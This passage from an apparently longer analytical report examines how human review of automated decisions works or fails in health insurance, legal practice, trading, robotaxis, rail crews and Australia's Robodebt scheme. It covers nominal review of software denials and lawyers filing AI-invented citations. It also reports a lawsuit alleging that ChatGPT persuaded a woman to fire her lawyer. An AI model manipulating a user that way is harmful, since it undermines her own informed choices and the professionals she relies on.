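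Radiology therefore doesn't refute the competition view. Hospitals still pay for a human to read scans mostly where law, payment and the software's limits all favour it. As with software engineers, the number of radiologists is only indirect evidence of how closely they check the software's output.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In health insurance, the argument is mostly about people who were already involved in deciding claims. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system used by the American insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or procedure justified. If it wasn't, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending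 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 15,000 hours. If the figures are right, these doctors were licensed and authorised to reverse a denial but had no time to find a reason to do so.

Cigna says that the press grossly mischaracterised PXDX. It describes the system as simple sorting technology, not AI, and says it helps pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap services. It also says that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay for a test that the insurer should have covered, and whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect how carefully the doctor checked its output.

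The other well-known case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving hospital. A class action filed in November 2023 alleges that the company cut off payment according to these estimates, overriding patients' doctors. The news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that report is correct, employees who were supposed to use judgment had little authority to depart from the software's estimates.

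UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff, families and care providers plan for what a patient will need, and that the company's medical directors base decisions on Medicare's criteria.

The lawsuit claims an error rate of 90%, because patients or their doctors won about nine in ten appeals. But it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with content moderation, the success rate of appeals is not the error rate for all decisions. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital treatment rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong or how many the software caused.

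Both cases have survived motions to dismiss, though with fewer claims. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth but let two contract claims continue, because the company had told patients in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The next month, a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna proceed, partly because the plan's wording assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. Neither judge ruled on whether the allegations were true.

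These contract claims could make a human check legally enforceable even where no statute requires one. But an insurer could respond by rewriting its documents, and few customers would notice, since most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer and don't read the plan before they join.

### Why insurers gain from missed errors

Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects claims worth $2,000 each, and 10% of the patients appeal and win. The insurer keeps an average of $1,800 per wrong denial. A reviewer who stopped one would cost the insurer that $1,800 plus the cost of her time. In the earlier model, the firm would bear a negative share of the harm.

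Better software doesn't by itself prevent wrongful denials, because an insurer could set it to deny more claims. A low premium doesn't prove that an insurer is efficient either, since customers can compare premiums much more easily than wrongful denials. Competition could therefore favor insurers whose human review is nominal over those whose review is effective.

Public anger can still hurt an insurer. In June 2025, dozens of American insurers pledged to simplify advance approval and confirmed that medical professionals would review every refusal made on clinical grounds. The pledge came after years of criticism, but federal officials announced it with a warning that they could regulate if the industry failed to keep it, so it is hard to attribute the pledge to customer pressure alone.

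### California reserves the denial for a clinician

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. The law doesn't stop software from approving care by itself.

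This has a human check the decision on which the insurer's and the patient's interests conflict most. It also costs less than reviewing every request. If an insurer approves 90% of requests automatically, its clinicians have to examine only the other 10%.

But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. Cigna's doctors were licensed and signed the denials, so a rule about who decides would not have been enough to stop what ProPublica described. California could argue that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case hasn't made the decision, but it would need records of how the insurer's reviewers work. The law does let regulators inspect the software, which may help.

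Other states have tried to define the review more precisely. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to examine each denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, but allows them to use one for administrative work.

State laws also leave large gaps. About two-thirds of Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans answer to federal regulators, who require a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial made on medical grounds and say that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for it. California imposes a similar duty, and in both cases it is hard to prove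 that the reviewer did more than sign the denial.

### WISeR pays companies from the savings

The federal government has since brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run for six years. It covers a limited set of services the government considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for worn knees. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it.

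Technology companies do the reviews with AI and other tools, and earn a share of the spending they prevent. The rules require an appropriately licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse. Suppose a company receives 15% of the savings and its software recommends refusing a $10,000 procedure. The company earns $1,500 if its clinician agrees and nothing if she disagrees, so it has a reason to hire clinicians who rarely overrule the software.

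The Medicare agency has tried to offset that incentive. It adjusts the companies' pay for quality, audits their decisions and can penalise them for wrongful refusals. Doctors can also resubmit a request as often as they like. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of a $15,000 penalty for a wrongful refusal would cancel the $1,500 gain. Whether the clinician's review is worth anything depends on how many wrongful refusals the auditors find.

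## Legal practice and the courts

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, much as an insurer's clinician vouches for a refusal, even if software did most of the work. But the filing is then read by an opponent motivated to find mistakes, and after that by a judge. When lawyers don't check the software's work, the evidence often ends up in a public ruling.

### What the rules ask of a lawyer

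In the United States, generally only licensed lawyers may practise law for others, though states disagree about what counts as practising law. Whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Lawyers must also be competent and supervise the people who work for them.

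The American Bar Association (ABA) applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. ABA opinions aren't binding, but most states base their conduct rules on the ABA's model. Under this one, lawyers can't leave their professional judgment to software, and they must check its citations before a filing goes to court. The opinion is more flexible about other work. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of a client's contracts, and found its summaries accurate, doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest, but remains responsible for all the work.

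The opinion also says that a tool built for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, which now looks optimistic. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some marketed as hallucination-free, made things up in 17–33% of queries. The tools have changed since then, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had relied on one. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill AI, which sells legal data.

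Proposals in some states would make the duty to check citations explicit. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations aren't fabricated. Existing rules cover invented cases, so these changes would mainly make the duty harder to overlook.

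### The lawyer who read for flow

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases instead of admitting the mistake.

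Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, but he wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca told the judge he had read it for flow and grammar, but he hadn't looked up the cases. The rules required an admitted lawyer to sign, but his oversight was nominal.

### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The count can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

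In October, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in the database, 885 from people without lawyers and 587 from lawyers. Yet people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, brought only 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, according to research in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. They therefore seem to file invented citations several times as often as lawyers do. This is some evidence that professional duties and training work, but the database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves, and lawyers have research databases that most other people can't afford.

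American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These lawyers had a duty to check and didn't do it properly, but more lawyers were also using AI. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The best available proxy is a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints described in *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The share of their text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

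On that measure, use grew 18-fold. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 11 American cases of invented material in 2023 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026, about a hundredfold increase in the annual rate over the same period. The problem therefore seems to have grown much faster than use, but the comparison is fragile. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of human text, real use would have grown from about 0.2% to 17%, or roughly 85-fold, which would explain most of the increase in cases. Judges have also learned to look for fakes.

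The count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the later figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. AI use probably didn't fall. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline in cases is real, then invented material is becoming rarer per AI-assisted filing.

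Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for fewer errors reaching the courts. Demir cites a study that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, but the newest model it mentions, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025. If Charlotin is right, lawyers may be checking no better than before.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted in the database, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support. A quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

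### What it costs to skip the reading

In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief written with the chatbot Claude. A law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

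Some penalties are far heavier. An Oregon case led to about $110,000 in sanctions and costs. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised.

But fines have become less common as a share of cases. By Langham's figures, American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (9%), although she writes that judges' patience "has evaporated". Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Lawyers were involved in about the same share of cases in both years, so a shift towards people without lawyers doesn't explain the drop. Some courts may not have decided on a penalty yet.

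Suppose a brief has 20 citations and a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs six minutes to check each one, so checking them all costs $600. Suppose also that one in 20 unchecked briefs contains a fake citation and courts catch half of those. The expected cost of a $3,000 fine, the median in Vaquill AI's count of lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, is then only $75 per brief. For a six-month suspension that cost the lawyer $100,000, it would be $2,500. A busy lawyer who expects only a fine can therefore save money by not checking, at least until clients find out. All the numbers except the fine are invented, but the example may help explain why a clear duty to check hasn't been enough.

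Opposing lawyers provide another check, since exposing a fake citation can damage the other side's case. Courts have started to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't done so when the citations turned out not to exist.

Software could also make checking cheaper. Demir tested whether AI models could pick the right description of what a cited case had decided. When the right answer was missing from the options, the six language models chose a wrong one in 38–86% of questions. The best model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a different kind of AI model agreed, and this check cost a fraction of a cent per question. A lawyer would still have to read the cases on which the two models disagreed, and some mistakes that both made would get through.

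### What corporate clients ask for

Large companies set terms for their law firms in documents called outside-counsel guidelines. Clauses on AI commonly require the firm to get the client's consent, protect confidential data and have a lawyer verify the output. Some also forbid billing for hours the software saved. A company can therefore ask for both human review and a lower bill. Most guidelines are private, so it is hard to say how many contain each demand.

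In a 2025 survey of 657 in-house legal professionals by the Association of Corporate Counsel and the software company Everlaw, 64% expected to depend less on outside firms because of the AI capabilities they were building themselves. Most had seen no savings from their outside firms' use of AI, and a majority planned to press for changes in pricing. If companies bring the work in-house, their own lawyers will review it, with no outside firm to share the blame for a mistake.

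Pricing also affects a firm's incentive to check AI output. According to a January 2026 report by the Thomson Reuters Institute and Georgetown Law, clients still paid for about 90% of legal work by the hour. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including time reviewing AI output. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour job to one hour of drafting and two of checking, at $500 an hour. The client pays $1,500, and the firm earns $1,000 of that by checking. Under a fixed fee of $1,500, the firm earns nothing extra for those two hours and gains by shortening them. Clients who want both careful review and fixed fees may need a way to verify that the review took place.

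### A law firm that runs on software

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a firm that provides its legal services through software. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a first reminder to the documents for a small-claims hearing. A polite chasing letter costs £2, the price of 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour.

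The regulator wanted assurances before it agreed. Garfield needs the client's approval for each step, and its software can't propose case law, which rules out the kind of error that embarrassed the lawyers in *Mata*. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Its co-founder, the lawyer Philip Young, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later, as Doctronic does with prescriptions in Utah. Once sampling begins, the client will often be the only person to see a letter before it goes out, and a client such as a plumber can confirm the details of the debt but probably can't tell if the software has made a legal mistake.

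Since 2021 Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, but each firm needs a lawyer responsible for compliance. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 that allows such ownership and can also let people or software without a licence provide some legal services. It has since narrowed the sandbox to focus on Utah residents whose legal needs go unmet. An early Stanford study of both states by Engstrom and colleagues (2022) found that most of the new providers still relied on lawyers. Outside investors have an interest in cheaper automated services, but letting them own a firm doesn't by itself change who must sign its filings.

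### People who never hire a lawyer

The licensing rules restrict who may act for others, but they don't stop people from representing themselves with a chatbot's help. A client can therefore bypass the lawyer without any firm deciding to remove one. *The New Pro Se* (2026) points out that AI may even affect whether a person with a grievance sues.

According to Law360 Pulse, the self-represented share of federal civil filings was about 11% from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but it isn't evidence of how many of these litigants would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and many could never have afforded one.

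These users are poorly equipped to oversee the software. *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a chatbot may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build on it, whereas a good lawyer would correct it. Their conversations may not be confidential either. A federal court in New York has held that a client's chatbot queries about a lawsuit weren't privileged, according to 600 Camp's *Two “Must Study” AI Opinions* (2026).

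New York's rules impose the same basic duty on everyone who signs a filing, whether or not they have a lawyer. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that the state's judges have spared non-lawyers large fines for AI mistakes. That leniency is understandable, but it leaves the opponent and the court to check the filings.

An insurer is seeking payment from OpenAI in a lawsuit that accuses the company of practising law without a licence. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. If the insurer wins, developers will have a reason to make chatbots refuse some legal questions or refer users to a lawyer, which might leave people who can't afford one without help.

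### Judges and arbitrators

Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors. They told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used chatbots, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review. Langham counts eight American entries in Charlotin's database for 2025 and 2026 for which a judge was responsible. A judge's invented citation can do more damage than a lawyer's, because it has legal force until someone corrects it.

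California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that address invented output. The EU's AI Act treats software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so Article 14's human oversight requirements will cover it once the postponed duties apply. The Act's preamble states that humans must still make the final decision.

Arbitration is a better test of whether people want a human to decide, because the parties choose their own procedure. In April 2025, a consumer asked a federal court in California to overturn an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. He argued that he had agreed to a decision by a human arbitrator. French law explicitly requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons.

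The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software analyses the documents and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the award. The human review makes the award easier to defend in court. But the arbitrator starts from the software's summary of the dispute, and reading the original documents closely enough to catch a missing argument would use up much of the time the software saves.

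## Regulated systems without a human check, and agencies that removed one

Trading is one of the most heavily regulated businesses, yet software places most stock market orders without anyone's approval because prices would move before a person could finish reading an order. An arbitrator, by contrast, can spend an afternoon checking a draft award.

### Limits in place of approvals

American brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Their software applies limits set by people to each order. It must block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because of its price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

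People have a larger role under EU rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. According to guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), this need not be a single button. Staff must also monitor the algorithms in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. If a strategy has run more than a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to place, someone must authorise it. EU law therefore requires supervisory monitoring of all algorithmic trading, but per-decision review only for orders that the software has already blocked.

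Crootof and colleagues point out that regulators could require a person to approve every trade. But dealers who couldn't update their prices quickly would charge more to cover the risk of trading at outdated prices, so the delay would raise investors' costs.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened.

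In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required anyone to. The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not tested the function again.

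At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the old function. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when volume was high and couldn't stop orders. While the system was still trading, the technology team tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

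In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost more than $460 million. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule.

The penalty was less than 3% of the loss. Knight bore most of the harm itself, so by the liability explanation it had good reason to pay for a cheap check, which might have taken a second technician an hour. It had also had a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system, but it fixed only that system. This looks like the rare-disaster problem from the earlier model, in which a firm can bear nearly the whole cost of a failure and still not prepare for one it hasn't seen.

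The SEC faulted Knight because its main risk monitor "relied entirely on human monitoring", whereas the rule required controls that would block the orders automatically. In this case the law required less dependence on a human overseer. The SEC thought the loss could have been averted if someone had taken a second look at the software before it started trading.

### From safety driver to remote adviser

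Regulators of self-driving taxis let companies remove the human in stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, a company must maintain a communication link to a remote operator and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

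For years Texas required no permit for driverless testing, but Tesla still put an employee in the passenger seat when it launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. It began offering rides without one only in January 2026. In California, which did require a permit that Tesla lacked, it kept a person behind the wheel. The law explains the drivers in California but not the employees in Austin, where Tesla presumably had its own doubts about the software or feared what a crash would cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving firms would predict such caution, though Tesla's lasted only until it trusted the software more.

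Remote staff take over part of the safety driver's job. Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of those vehicles are always parked or charging, so each person covers fewer than 43 on the road. At over 400,000 rides a week, this staffing comes to less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests for help.

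Waymo's remote assistance workers mostly answer questions from its cars. When a car's software can't determine whether a lane is closed, it sends camera images to a worker, who can suggest a way through, and the software decides whether to follow the suggestion. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Senator Edward Markey that its staff had never driven a car remotely. Some employees in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

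Senator Markey questioned seven developers of self-driving vehicles. His office (2026) reported in March that only Tesla said its remote staff may control the car, and that only Waymo had remote staff overseas. The companies wouldn't disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

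That missing number matters because a remote adviser usually helps only when the car requests it. This arrangement is therefore much better at catching cases the software flags as uncertain than mistakes it makes with high confidence. A safety driver who sees the car heading for a hole in the road can brake, but if the software confidently classifies the hole as a shadow, the car sends no request to the remote adviser.

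One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day but far too few when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

A regulator could set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. China long required roughly one operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and has since loosened the rule, according to a post on the website Human Progress (2026). At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty. If each cost $30 an hour, remote oversight would cost $10 per car-hour instead of about 70 cents. Some of the extra money would pay for closer monitoring, since a person watching only three cars might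 notice a mistake that a car had missed.

### Is the empty car safer?

Waymo's best argument for leaving the driver out is its crash record. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

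Waymo's researchers led the study, although a journal reviewed it. Human drivers don't report every crash, so the comparison depends on how the researchers corrected for the missing ones. The study also covered too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even ordinary drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in the 57 million miles studied. The results don't show what a safety driver would add, since they compare the software with people driving alone. But they make it harder to justify a safety driver by citing the average human's record.

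Some politicians want a person on board anyway. California's legislature twice passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Boston's city council considered a similar requirement for self-driving cars in 2025. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City. New York State already has a rule about drivers, so companies there have to get it changed rather than defeat a new one.

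A robotaxi company can't keep the driver as a precaution and compete on something else, because the driver's wages are most of what it hopes to save. It faces pressure to remove the driver even in a city with no rival robotaxis, since ordinary taxis already compete on price. California's permits have done more to make companies satisfy an official at each step than to resist that pressure.

### Empty metros and crewed freight trains

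Metro trains have carried passengers without staff on board since the early 1980s, first in Kobe, Japan, and then in Lille, France. Paris converted its oldest line, Line 1, in 2011 and 2012. People in a control centre supervise these trains. Running them without staff on board is much easier because the track is in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have doors along the platform edge to keep people off it.

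A long freight train doesn't always need a crew. Since 2018, the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron ore trains about 2.4 km long in Western Australia with nobody on board, supervised from Perth, some 1,500 km away. Its private railway crosses some roads but runs through nearly empty country. American freight trains also cross public roads, can be nearly 5 km long and often carry dangerous chemicals.

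The track therefore explains part of the difference, but not why American freight trains have two people on board instead of one. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on crew sizes by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, says that crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Until 2024 no federal regulation specifically set a minimum crew size, yet most trains kept both.

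Union contracts are the most likely reason. The large railroads' union agreements have generally required a conductor, and the companies tried for years to negotiate that requirement away. One union, SMART-TD, represents train crews at all of the largest railroads but only some of the smaller ones, where one-person crews have been more common. As with United's 737s, unions kept a person on board before any rule required it.

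### Who has to prove it

In July 2013 a runaway oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because accident data didn't establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA issued a crew-size rule in April 2024.

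Under the 2024 rule, a train needs two crew members by default. Smaller railroads can keep long-standing one-person operations if they notify the FRA and meet safety conditions, such as having a device that stops the train when the engineer doesn't respond. They can start new ones on the same terms if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need approval for one-person operations and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer".

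Between 2019 and 2024, the burden of proof changed more than the evidence did. In 2019 the FRA wanted data showing that one-person train crews were more dangerous, but by 2024 it wanted railroads to show that they weren't. When serious accidents are rare, neither side can prove much, so the side that has to supply the proof tends to lose.

The FRA gave reasons for its caution. Trains had become longer, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Automatic systems that prevent collisions and speeding were new to many railroads, and the agency listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that these systems don't perform. It also heard from railway workers. One former engineer described a small child on the track who didn't react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and warned the child off, the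 engineer said.

Railroads replied that the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews were less safe, and that its approval test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". They also objected that its estimate of the rule's cost, $6.6 million over ten years, left out the largest cost, the wages they could no longer save. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. It held that a safety agency doesn't have to wait for enough crashes to produce firm statistics, and it saw no proof that the FRA would refuse sound applications. How the FRA treats applications will be easier to judge once a large railroad has applied.

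The rule remained in force in the autumn, though railroad groups asked the full court in September to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). Congress may go further than the rule. In May a House committee voted 54–11 to add rail safety measures, including two-person crews, to a transport bill. President Trump supported the change, and the committee's Republican chairman, Sam Graves, opposed it (The Spokesman-Review, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*). Reports differ on whether the requirement covers all freight trains or only those with especially hazardous cargo. In November, Land Line's *Bathroom break for truckers?* (2026) still referred to the "House version" of the bill, so the bill had apparently not become law.

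Supporters of the two-person crew rule often cite the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which spilled toxic chemicals. Graves pointed out that three people were in that train's cab. He also said trains could run from a dispatch centre with nobody on board, according to The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*. The rail safety bill would also create a federal framework for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that the railroads' trade association called this hypocrisy. If trucks lose their drivers while trains must keep two people, some freight could move to the roads, and the rule would protect fewer train crews than its supporters hope.

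The law here has become stricter under presidents of both parties, although the industry's largest companies wanted fewer people. The engineers' union, BLET, thanked the Trump administration for defending a rule written by the Biden administration. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition steadily weakens rules. It fits better with the union having enough political influence to turn its contract gains into law.

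### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency removed human review from its debt checks even though it had no competitors to undercut it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and went fully online in 2016. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits and had already included the expected savings in its budget.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year or for a period of employment. When the figures didn't match what people had reported, staff used to investigate, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the software sent the person a request for an explanation. If no usable explanation came back, it spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

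Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$510 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her A$6,630, although she owes nothing.

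Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid around A$751 million that it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

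In 2014 the government's own lawyers advised the social services department that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

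Anyone could appeal to a person, but an appeal could correct one person's bill without changing the method that produced it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled several times that an average couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish his decisions, and the department didn't challenge them but kept sending bills to everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

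A human check wouldn't have been expensive. Three hours of a caseworker's time for each of the 433,000 people, at A$50 an hour, would have cost about A$65 million, far less than the compensation. But a caseworker with the payslips would have found that many of the debts didn't exist, and that would have eliminated the projected savings. The agency was much like an insurer that profits from wrongful refusals, except that its customers couldn't switch to another provider. According to the commission, the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

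The commission recommended a clear legal framework for automation in government, with plain-language explanations, an accessible route to review, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. Such experts could have found the flaw in Robodebt by working through a single case like the one above. The commission didn't propose that a person approve every automated decision.

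## Whether the human who is kept can change the outcome

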